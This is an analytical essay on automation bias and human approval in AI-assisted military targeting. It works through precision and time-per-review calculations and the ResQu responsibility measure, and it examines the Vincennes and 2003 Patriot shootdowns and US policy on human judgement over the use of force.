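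These participants and this software suit a study of targeting much better than students and aircraft silhouettes do. The result is a reason not to assume that soldiers approve whatever appears on the screen. But an officer who rejects a strike on a crowded building may be objecting to the casualties rather than to the algorithm. To distinguish these motives, we would need to know whether the same officer would have accepted the same recommendation from a human analyst.

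The benefit of explanations is uncertain because reducing people's aversion to machine recommendations helps only if the extra recommendations they accept are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

An Australian project also found that people do not always defer. Its researchers observed participants making decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations, rather than surveying them about what they would do. They write for the Australian Army Research Centre that most researchers assume people will give an aid's data at least some consideration, but that their own findings suggest this may not be so. If they are right, a staff could buy an aid, train people to use it, and find that they still decide as they did before.

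Much less is known about how operators decide to deploy autonomous weapons. Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025), in *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, searched three large databases for research on what influences this decision. They screened 642 publications and found none that directly examined how operators in the field make it. Most dealt with the weapons' governance, design or development. The review lists organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands as subjects that still need study.

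The experiments with aircraft and robots cannot fill this gap, because their participants accept or reject an identification that already exists. The operator of an unsupervised munition has to decide whether to launch it before it has identified anything. Automation bias at that point might mean sending the weapon over a road with civilian traffic because the last twenty flights had gone well. To study that, researchers would need to vary the weapon's past record, the search area and the pressure to launch, and measure which of these changed the operator's decision.

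### From one person to a staff

In the aircraft and robot experiments, people gave their own answer before they received any advice, so researchers could see exactly what the advice changed. In targeting, the analyst often sees the machine's answer first, because the box is already on the image when they open it. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" had no earlier answer to defend. The experiments measure how easily people give up a judgement they have made, but they don't measure how often operators would form their own judgement when the machine has already supplied one. Asking people to commit to an answer first may also have made them more independent than they would be at work.

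The exercises were also too short for complacency to develop. According to Lyell and Coiera, a long record of success makes an aid's errors hard to catch, and an aid that is wrong half the time over ten or twelve rounds cannot build one. The exercises could not measure omission errors either. In the aircraft experiment, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not see what people missed when the aid gave none. Omission errors may be the more common failure in practice, since an analyst has little reason to open the thousands of images without a box.

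Results for one person don't predict how well a staff will catch mistakes together. Suppose each of two officers would accept a wrong label 8 per cent of the time. If they examine the image separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept the label in only 0.64 per cent of cases (0.08 × 0.08). If the second officer sees only the first one's report, the figure stays close to 8 per cent. It could be higher, because each may take less care, believing the other has checked. A third person may also stop the mistake because they happen to know that farm tankers use the orchard.

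Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams, partly because an organisation can over-rely on an aid even when its members do not. If a unit's procedures require analysts to pass on every label above a certain score, an analyst who does so is following orders and might still do well in the aircraft test. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes such cases in its definition, which covers organisations that favour a system's output despite contradictory information. A test of individuals would miss this problem because the over-reliance is in the unit's procedures.

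The number of recommendations matters as well. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect people's responses to a recommendation from how they affect the scale and speed of attacks. The experiments address only people's responses. If a staff receives 100 recommendations a day, ten of them wrong, and accepts 18 per cent of the wrong ones, as the civilians did, it will make about two mistakes a day. A staff as careful as the cadets that receives 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them wrong, will make about eight.

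## What a final human approval can change

A person who must approve each attack can stop some of an aid's mistakes. We can estimate how many from the earlier list of 585 flagged objects, which contained 90 targets and 495 false alarms. Suppose an officer reviews every object, approves 95 per cent of the targets and stops 80 per cent of the false alarms.

- Targets approved: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5
- False alarms approved: 0.20 × 495 = 99
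- Precision after review: 85.5 ÷ (85.5 + 99) ≈ 46 per cent

The officer's review triples the list's precision of 15 per cent. It spares 396 tankers, buses and farm machines and loses only four or five real targets. Even so, more than half of what this capable officer approves is not a target, because the original list contained so many false alarms. If the same officer started from the shorter list of 172 objects that a higher threshold would produce, precision would reach about 78 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because the false alarms that survive a high threshold look most like launchers. Reviewing either list cannot recover the targets the aid missed.

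The calculation assumes that the officer's evidence could expose any of the aid's mistakes. Suppose half the false alarms come from a faulty database entry that lists a farm depot as a missile unit's vehicle park. The aid gives a higher score to everything parked there, and the officer approves all of those false alarms because he or she checks them against the same entry.

- False alarms approved: 247.5 + (0.20 × 247.5) = 297
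- Precision after review: 85.5 ÷ (85.5 + 297) ≈ 22 per cent

The officer is as careful as before and has the same right to refuse. A second officer of equal skill, whose own mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would raise precision from 46 to 80 per cent if neither relied on the faulty record, but only from 22 to 24 per cent if both did. Even a reviewer who relied on the record but made no other mistakes could not raise precision above 27 per cent.

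Information about the depot that doesn't come from the entry would help, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the district. Independent evidence therefore matters as much as the right to refuse.

### Less than three minutes each

Looking for independent evidence takes time. In another invented case, a headquarters receives 5,000 nominations a day, each a proposal to treat something as a target. Twenty reviewers share them, each working a 12-hour shift without a break.

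(20 × 720 minutes) ÷ 5,000 = 2.88 minutes per nomination

The Washington Post reported that vetting an Israeli recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, so the average here is just under the reported minimum. If one nomination in ten needed half an hour, those 500 cases would take 15,000 minutes, more than the 14,400 available to all the reviewers combined.

The reviewers could sort the cases first. Spending one minute on each of 4,500 routine nominations would leave almost 20 minutes for each of the other 500. But a person or program has to decide which cases are routine, and a nomination based on a faulty record may look routine. If the cases are sorted by the aid's score, the errors to which it assigns the highest confidence will get the one-minute review.

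Published rates for the Maven Smart System are hard to compare with this case because they count different things. A nomination may never lead to a recommendation to attack, a commander may reject the recommendation, and one target may need several strikes. The fivefold increase that Manson attributes to language models is in Maven's capacity to process targets. The two other figures reported for Maven imply the following times.

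| Rate | What it counts | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 a day, shared by 20 reviewers | Nominations, in the invented case | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour, if 20 people shared them | Good decisions, which army leaders hope for | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 in four hours, by one person | Strikes planned, according to Palantir's Sankar | 14 seconds |

None of these figures is a count of attacks. The 14 seconds would be alarming if the planner were also the last person expected to notice that a target was wrong, but the planner may be assigning aircraft to targets that other people examined weeks earlier.

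Supporters of these systems reply that software that does the collecting and matching leaves people more time to think, so the time spent on the final decision is the wrong thing to measure. Ekelhof allows that autonomous technologies might increase human control this way, by giving people a better understanding of what is happening. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, makes a similar promise in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. He describes a network of AI agents that speeds up the flow of information while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

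Suppose a case used to take an officer 60 minutes to prepare and 10 minutes to judge, so that a 12-hour shift covered about ten cases. Software then cuts the preparation to five minutes. The officer can still take ten cases and spend 67 minutes judging each one, or spend the same 10 minutes on each and take 48 cases. Which of these happens depends on how many targets the commander demands.

In the joint targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the US military expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV. This suggests that reviewers will face more cases. Critics warned at a congressional hearing on 16 September that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). To keep the time for judgement, a headquarters would have to limit the number of cases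 per reviewer and accept that some nominations would wait.

### A measure of the reviewer's share

An officer may have time and authority and still have little effect on what gets attacked. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure that effect. They distinguish *role responsibility*, the duties for which an operator is accountable, from *causal responsibility*, what the operator actually contributes to the outcome, and they measure only the second.

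It uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is, expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. An event that happens 98 times in 100 has only 0.14 bits, because anyone can guess the result and nearly always be right. For a weapon that classifies objects and then involves a person, the measure is

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

where Y is the aid's classification and Z is whether an attack follows. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attack before one knows what the aid reported, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Douer and Meyer attribute what remains to the human. A value of 0 means that the aid's output settles the outcome, and a value of 1 means that it gives no clue to it.

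Suppose an aid recommends attack in half of all cases and the reviewer can engage only those. In the other half, the aid's answer rules out an attack, so no uncertainty remains. If the reviewer approves 98 per cent of the recommendations, the average uncertainty left once the aid's answer is known is 0.5 × 0.141 = 0.071 bits. An attack follows in 49 per cent of all cases, so the entropy of the outcome is almost exactly one bit. Dividing the remaining uncertainty by this entropy gives the reviewer a responsibility of about 0.07.

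| Share of recommendations approved | Uncertainty left once the aid's answer is known | Total uncertainty | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.071 bits | 1.000 bits | 0.07 |
| 70% | 0.441 bits | 0.934 bits | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.500 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.62 |

The first reviewer's score of 0.07 does not show that they are careless. If 98 per cent of the recommendations are correct, someone who studies each of them for an hour and judges them all correctly will also approve 98 per cent and get the same score. The score measures how predictable a reviewer's answers are, but not why. Nor does a high score prove care, since a reviewer who tossed a coin over every recommendation would score 0.62. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, an army would have to check which recommendations each of them refused.

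Douer and Meyer calculate how good automation lowers an operator's share of responsibility. They model a rational operator who knows how accurate the aid is and can also engage objects that the aid rejected. They use d′ to measure how well the operator and the aid can each tell targets from other objects. In their main example, where one object in five is a target, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the aid's d′ is more than double the operator's, and it is close to zero once the aid's d′ is more than triple. If the two are equally good, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent, and if they are equally bad it is 60 to 80 per cent, because the operator has little reason to rely on a poor aid.

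They found that even when the aid's d′ is three times the operator's, the operator's responsibility rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent if the two apply very different standards of proof, for instance because the operator considers a wrongful attack far worse than the designers did. This matters particularly for civilians, because a commander who is no better than the software at recognising launchers can still have a large effect on the outcome by refusing to attack on evidence that the designers thought sufficient.

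The model also assumes that the operator and the aid observe different, uncorrelated properties of an object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share of the responsibility only when they contribute independent information or a better ability to choose what to do. Applying the formula above to the list of 585 gives the same result. The officer who stops 80 per cent of the false alarms has a responsibility of about 0.40, compared with about 0.23 for the officer who shares the faulty record.

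The measure is better suited to comparing designs than to judging a person after an attack. Because it averages over many cases, it does not assess a reviewer's decision to approve a particular strike despite having a photograph of children in the courtyard. It also gives refusing a strike on an empty shed the same weight as refusing a strike on a hospital. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their first version ignores time and assumes the system does not change as people learn. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, presents its analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

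### Where judgement enters

Douer and Meyer also find that a person who must approve each engagement and a person who can only veto it may have the same causal responsibility, because both combine the same information in the same way. They leave out time, which in practice distinguishes the two roles. The roles also differ in what happens if the person does nothing, since an engagement that needs approval does not go ahead, while one that is only subject to veto does.

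| Form of control | What people settle beforehand | What a person can still change | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each engagement | The target list, the selection standards and the aid's threshold | Whether to attack this object | No attack |
| Supervision with a veto | The same, plus the class of target, the area and the period in which the weapon may attack by itself | Whether to stop this attack, in the seconds available | The attack goes ahead |
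| No supervision after activation | The class of target, the area and the duration | Nothing | The attack goes ahead |

When an operator does not respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a system that requires approval does not attack, but one that attacks unless vetoed does. Requiring approval is therefore safer where civilians are near. But when a missile is ten seconds from a ship, requiring approval could result in the loss of the ship if the operator does nothing.

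With no supervision, the limits set before launch have to do the work of a refusal. Suppose an operator sends a munition to search ten square kilometres of farmland for launchers. The area contains 30 lorries and tankers, and the munition's classifier mistakes 5 per cent of such vehicles for launchers. If it examines each vehicle once and its errors are unrelated, the chance that it will mistake at least one for a launcher is

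1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 per cent

If the operator confines the search to two square kilometres with six such vehicles, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. A shorter flight also helps, because fewer vehicles have time to drive into the area. The operator could instead narrow the target class to launchers with the missile arm raised, which would exclude most tankers but also every launcher that is moving. To choose well among these limits, the operator has to know how many lorries use the area.

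Some weapons combine the arrangements. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find something to attack) that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight. An operator may have chosen the target vehicle on a screen, but at that stage can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside it.

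### Control and agency across the system

In Ekelhof's account of NATO, human control begins before the targeting cycle. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, has to decide that military action is needed. It sets the objectives and restrictions and approves broad sets of targets. The joint force commander turns these into tasks, which the staff turns into a prioritised list. Ekelhof wants the debate to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous *targeting*, because so much of this work happens far from any weapon. The debate would then include the software that helps write the list.

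Control distributed in this way can prevent attacks that no final reviewer would have questioned. If the council forbids strikes on dams, the rule protects every dam the staff has correctly identified, even when the final reviewer has three minutes and knows nothing about flooding. But the rule fails if the database wrongly lists a dam as a bunker. Ekelhof also notes that political guidance is often broad and vague, and quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that people caught up in daily work can slip into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

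Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks "control" is too narrow a word because it suggests a person directing a tool that has no influence on them. She prefers *agency*, the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that people and AI systems exercise it jointly. On this view of *distributed agency*, the analyst's and the classifier's shares depend on how the two work together. An analyst who studies an image before consulting the classifier has more room for choice than one who opens the image with the classifier's box already drawn, although both use the same software.

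Bode criticises the common military practice of listing what people do best and what machines do best, then dividing the work accordingly. Such lists assume that each side's strengths stay the same after the division, but handing a task to a machine creates new weaknesses, such as difficulty staying alert while supervising it. She also warns that decision-support systems can search huge amounts of data for patterns but leave out the context people need to understand human behaviour. For example, a program might find that a man visits the same building every Thursday but have no record that his mother lives there.

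Ekelhof's idea is more useful for finding where people can impose limits. Bode's helps explain why a person at one of those points may already be thinking in the aid's terms. Neither idea specifies how much evidence or time an approval requires. Officials may also misread "distributed agency" as meaning that the machine shares the blame. Bode's account doesn't support this reading, because she stresses that AI systems embody the choices of the people who designed and trained them. Under her account, more people may have to answer for an attack, and the person who approved it is not excused.

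### The dispute over final approval

Critics of final approval argue that it can reassure the public without protecting anyone. Bode warns that a human added at the end of an automated process may be "ornamental", because the rules requiring one usually don't address what that person needs in order to judge. Douer and Meyer expect the problem to grow as automation improves, because armies may keep people in the loop merely to satisfy regulations. They also assert that future weapons will almost certainly surpass people at telling combatants from non-combatants, but this is an assumption of their model, which cannot demonstrate it.

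One consequence is that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The officer with the faulty record could end up in this position. An inquiry would find that officer's name on 297 wrongful approvals, but the file might not mention the clerk who made the entry or the engineers who let it raise the scores.

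The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that working inside a fast, data-driven system changes how operators think, so that they come to treat people as items to process and lose some of the capacity for moral judgement that human control was supposed to preserve. If she is right, giving reviewers more time would not be enough, because they would spend it checking whether the data were in order. Her argument is philosophical, and she does not measure how far this happens. Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were reluctant to accept recommendations with heavy collateral damage, which suggests that it does not happen to everyone.

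Defenders of final approval can cite Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and it requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. A person who examines the case just before the attack is well placed to meet both duties. That person may have newer information than anyone who wrote the target list, and can judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, which no classifier's score measures.

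There is also a moral argument for human approval. A named officer who has to approve a killing can be asked for reasons, can feel the gravity of the decision, and can refuse for a reason that nobody wrote into the rules. Some people think a person is owed at least this much before others kill them, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, so accuracy figures cannot settle the argument.

The figures support keeping the officer. Even with the faulty record, the review stopped 198 of the 495 false alarms, and abolishing it would put those 198 objects back on the list for attack. Critics have shown that an approval is weak when the reviewer lacks time, independent evidence or the authority to refuse. This is a better reason to give reviewers those things than to abolish the approval.

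Having a reviewer can nevertheless make a staff less careful elsewhere. Suppose the staff lowers the threshold to find more targets, confident that the officer will catch the extra mistakes. The list grows from 585 objects to 1,085, with 95 targets and 990 false alarms. If the officer performs as before and is not misled by a faulty record, the officer will sign off on about 90 targets and 198 false alarms. Compared with the original threshold, that is a gain of fewer than five targets and twice as many wrongful approvals.

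### US policy on human judgement

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Douer and Meyer quote the same phrase from an earlier version. The phrase does not specify what level is appropriate or when in the targeting cycle people must exercise judgment, so an operator's choice of target class, area and duration before launch could satisfy it.

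In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unconfirmed whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording remains the best available guide.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. The update may have to deal with that disagreement, which matters because a program that only ranks targets on a screen is not a weapon, yet it may influence who is attacked more than a missile's guidance system does.

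The revised targeting doctrine anticipates more AI autonomy than the directive's wording suggests. The Pentagon has not published it, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy. According to NDTV, the doctrine says that a human in the loop initiates actions in current systems, and it describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would change the human role from approval to supervision. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

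Asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. If approving a strike counts as critical but accepting a database entry does not, the official's assurance would also be true in the case of the officer with the faulty record.

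Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people would need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended. That confidence has to come from testing and monitoring during use. A review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in guidance and staffing for this work, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

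The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI weapons and projects, a sample too small to represent the rest. Four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, though some of the projects were at an early stage. A 2021 memo sets out the tenets, which do not have the force of a departmental instruction. The office that helps teach them had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Without such monitoring, an officer who approves the system's recommendations may never learn that the share of real targets among those approvals has fallen from 46 per cent to 22.

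## Supervised air defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar to computers and missiles, tracked the airliner accurately the whole time. Aegis can fire without human approval, but Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key himself.

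The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who compared data tapes from the Vincennes with the crew's testimony. Fogarty worked for Central Command, whose task force had agreed to the attack, so his conclusions about blame call for some caution. The tapes are harder to dispute. They show the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, and sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same.

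### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. By then Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. The radar picked up the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for any aircraft taking off from Iran.

The next label came from a transponder, a radio on an aircraft that answers queries with a code. Airliners answer in a mode that military aircraft also use, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. The ship's identification supervisor was using a separate query unit that accepted replies from a set distance, which did not adjust as the aircraft moved. He left it at the airport's distance for almost 90 seconds. The unit then showed a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty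 thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol. From then on, the information existed in several conflicting forms.

| Form | What it contained | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis track record | The civilian code and a steady climb | Anyone who selected the track on a console |
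| Separate query unit | One military code, probably from the airport | The identification supervisor |
| Console read-out | Altitude, speed and code, as numbers | Console operators, but rarely the captain |
| Large screens | A symbol, its course and the F-14 tag, with no live altitude | The captain and his senior officers |
| Voice circuits | "F-14", and later "descending" | Everyone listening |

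The tag recorded the supervisor's conclusion but not his evidence, so an officer looking at the large screen could not tell that "F-14" rested on a single reading that did not recur.

People had chances to correct the mistake. The supervisor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) blames the poor light, a difference in time zones and the flight's delay. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. On Sides, Commander David Carlson concluded that it was an airliner because it was climbing steadily and giving off no fighter radar signals. According to Cox, Carlson didn't pass this on because he assumed the Aegis ship had better information.

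Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. Around 06:50 his forward gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks. He first heard that the aircraft might be a threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire. He depended for information about it on an officer beside him, call sign Golf Whiskey, who was also reporting to the task force by radio.

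Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer into that seat, which left a less experienced man to coordinate the air-defence team. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought this had removed a double check. The new coordinator struggled with his console and kept pressing "engage" when it displayed "select weapon", while a colleague pressed the request for missile guidance more than twenty times.

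Cox reports that some other captains thought Rogers had brought the emergency on himself by pursuing the boats aggressively. The pursuit took Vincennes into Iranian waters. If the captains were right, his decision to pursue the boats, made before the airliner took off, partly explains the shootdown.

### The reported descent

To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to select it on a console, read its altitude and compare it with an earlier reading. Operators on Vincennes could do this. They gave the aircraft's altitude in radio warnings as 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 feet, and each figure matched the tapes.

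Department of Defense investigators found that Rogers received correct altitudes until 06:53:45, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Soon afterwards the tactical information coordinator, one of the console operators, began reporting that it was descending. When Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05, the airliner was above 12,000 feet and still climbing.

Nobody has established why the coordinator reported a descent when his own console showed a climb. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had read out only the distance and that others took it for altitude. A listener who heard "eleven, ten, nine" could have thought the aircraft was diving from 11,000 feet to 9,000. Navy medical experts proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which the coordinator, once he was sure that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

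Several sailors later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. According to Fogarty, one of them was remembering the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling towards the sea. The ship's official report described the aircraft as at 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. His account was probably based on a correct console reading that had been assigned to the wrong moment.

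A changed track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first listed the airliner as track 4474, and Sides listed it as 4131. The computers matched the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, 4474 was reused for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly aircraft.

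Fogarty concluded that no such mix-up had occurred, because the two aircraft never had the same number at the same time, but someone could still have used the airliner's old number. The tapes show that an operator briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when the aircraft newly assigned that number was flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it was about 380. But the tapes did not record what Rogers or Golf Whiskey selected on their consoles, so they cannot confirm Cox's account. The old number also does not explain the account of the coordinator, who remembered giving the altitude at each mile as the aircraft came closer, which he could not have done while following an aircraft 100 miles away.

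### Rejected data, or a false picture?

Kahn and colleagues use the case as their example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner. Crowe contradicts this in his review of the investigation, writing that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The system held a correct altitude, speed and code, but it never displayed that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

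A weaker version of their reading is more credible. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Golf Whiskey had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but didn't look at it. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he considered reliable.

The alternative is that sensors, displays, voice reports and expectations together produced a false picture, which the crew then acted on in good faith.

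| Fact | If the crew rejected correct data | If the whole arrangement produced a false picture |
|---|---|---|
| The crew thought the aircraft was an F-14 | Hard to explain, since they got this from a machine and believed it | A military code from the airport became attached to the airliner |
| Golf Whiskey did not check the altitude | Explained, if he generally preferred people's word to a display | Explained by his radio work and by several colleagues who agreed |
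| The coordinator reported a descent | Explained only if he saw the climb and dismissed it | Possibly explained by a misheard distance or by expectation |
| The captain of Sides recognised an airliner | Explained only if he trusted such data more | He had no gunfight to manage and no military code of his own |

The second interpretation covers more of the facts, especially the F-14 label, which began with *too much* trust in a machine reading. But an explanation that treats everything in the room as a cause is hard to refute, and this one still doesn't explain why one man reported the opposite of what his console showed.

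Agreement among the crew made the mistake harder to notice. Three others supported the coordinator's report, but Crowe doubted that they had reached the same conclusion independently. If all four had heard the same voice on the same circuit, their agreement was no stronger evidence than one person's report.

Rogers also counted the aircraft's silence against it. The ship sent some of its warnings on a military frequency, although the task force had told arriving ships that airliners would not answer there. The other warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by course and speed, and Fogarty judged that pilots could not easily tell which aircraft was meant. An innocent airliner was therefore almost as likely to stay silent as a fighter, so silence was only weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

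Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because Rogers would still have faced an "assumed enemy" that kept approaching and did not reply. If Crowe was right, an altitude display alone would not have saved the airliner, and the standing order that labelled it an enemy at take-off mattered more.

When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew but faulted Commander Lustig for not verifying what he told the captain. Fogarty praised Aegis in his report, yet he also recommended giving it an option to show altitude on the large screens and a query unit that followed the selected aircraft. Crowe asked for more work on the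 displays so that a captain could pick out the vital data without looking back and forth between them.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, they were not fighting gunboats at the time. Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army used in Iraq against ballistic missiles. Its operators could approve each launch or let the computer fire while they watched.

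Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in March and April, killing three airmen. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that in a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents and warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

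The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004, which makes it possible to follow the mistake:

- **Classification.** The battery's computer took the descending jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its rules covered such missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been narrower and based on what Iraq had.
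- **Identification.** The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery had not loaded the codes for another mode that might have identified it.
- **Network.** Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- **Time and training.** The crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

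The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. A person approved the launch, but every source of information that person could consult either supported it or was missing.

Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* discusses the death of the F/A-18 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In this case the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes how headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The people involved could still stop an attack, but they understood the order as a preparation and did not realise that an attack was about to begin. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

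Patriot's targets were very rare. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, among some 41,000 coalition flights. Each flight could pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries, so the crews and computers had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million gives an expected two mistakes, so a system can be extremely reliable per observation and still shoot down two friendly aircraft in a month.

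The transponder query was supposed to catch these cases. The board found that the query had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also found that the air-defence systems did not share a common picture, and that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

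### The ironies of automation

The board wanted operators to have more control. Twenty years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had used examples from factories and power stations to explain why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, and leave the operator with whatever they don't know how to automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both tasks become harder because the machine does the rest.

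Skill is the first thing operators lose when they only supervise a system. Someone who controls a process by hand every day learns how it responds, but someone who only watches gets no such practice and still has to take over when something unusual happens. Patriot crews had little chance to learn from real attacks. There were nine missiles in a month and about 60 batteries, so if one battery dealt with each missile, an average battery would have met one roughly every seven months. Most crews had never seen a real missile on the display, and that experience would have helped them to doubt a false one.

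Operators who monitor an automatic system can also lose context. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A Patriot operator may know what the system is displaying now but not how the situation developed, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to find out.

People also cannot monitor a display well for long when almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when they fail.

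Even a practised operator cannot check a decision by repeating it in real time if engineers gave it to the computer because the computer can weigh more data, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. To do that for the Tornado, the Patriot crew needed to know that friendly jets returned along that route and that Iraq was unlikely to have the type of missile shown on the screen.

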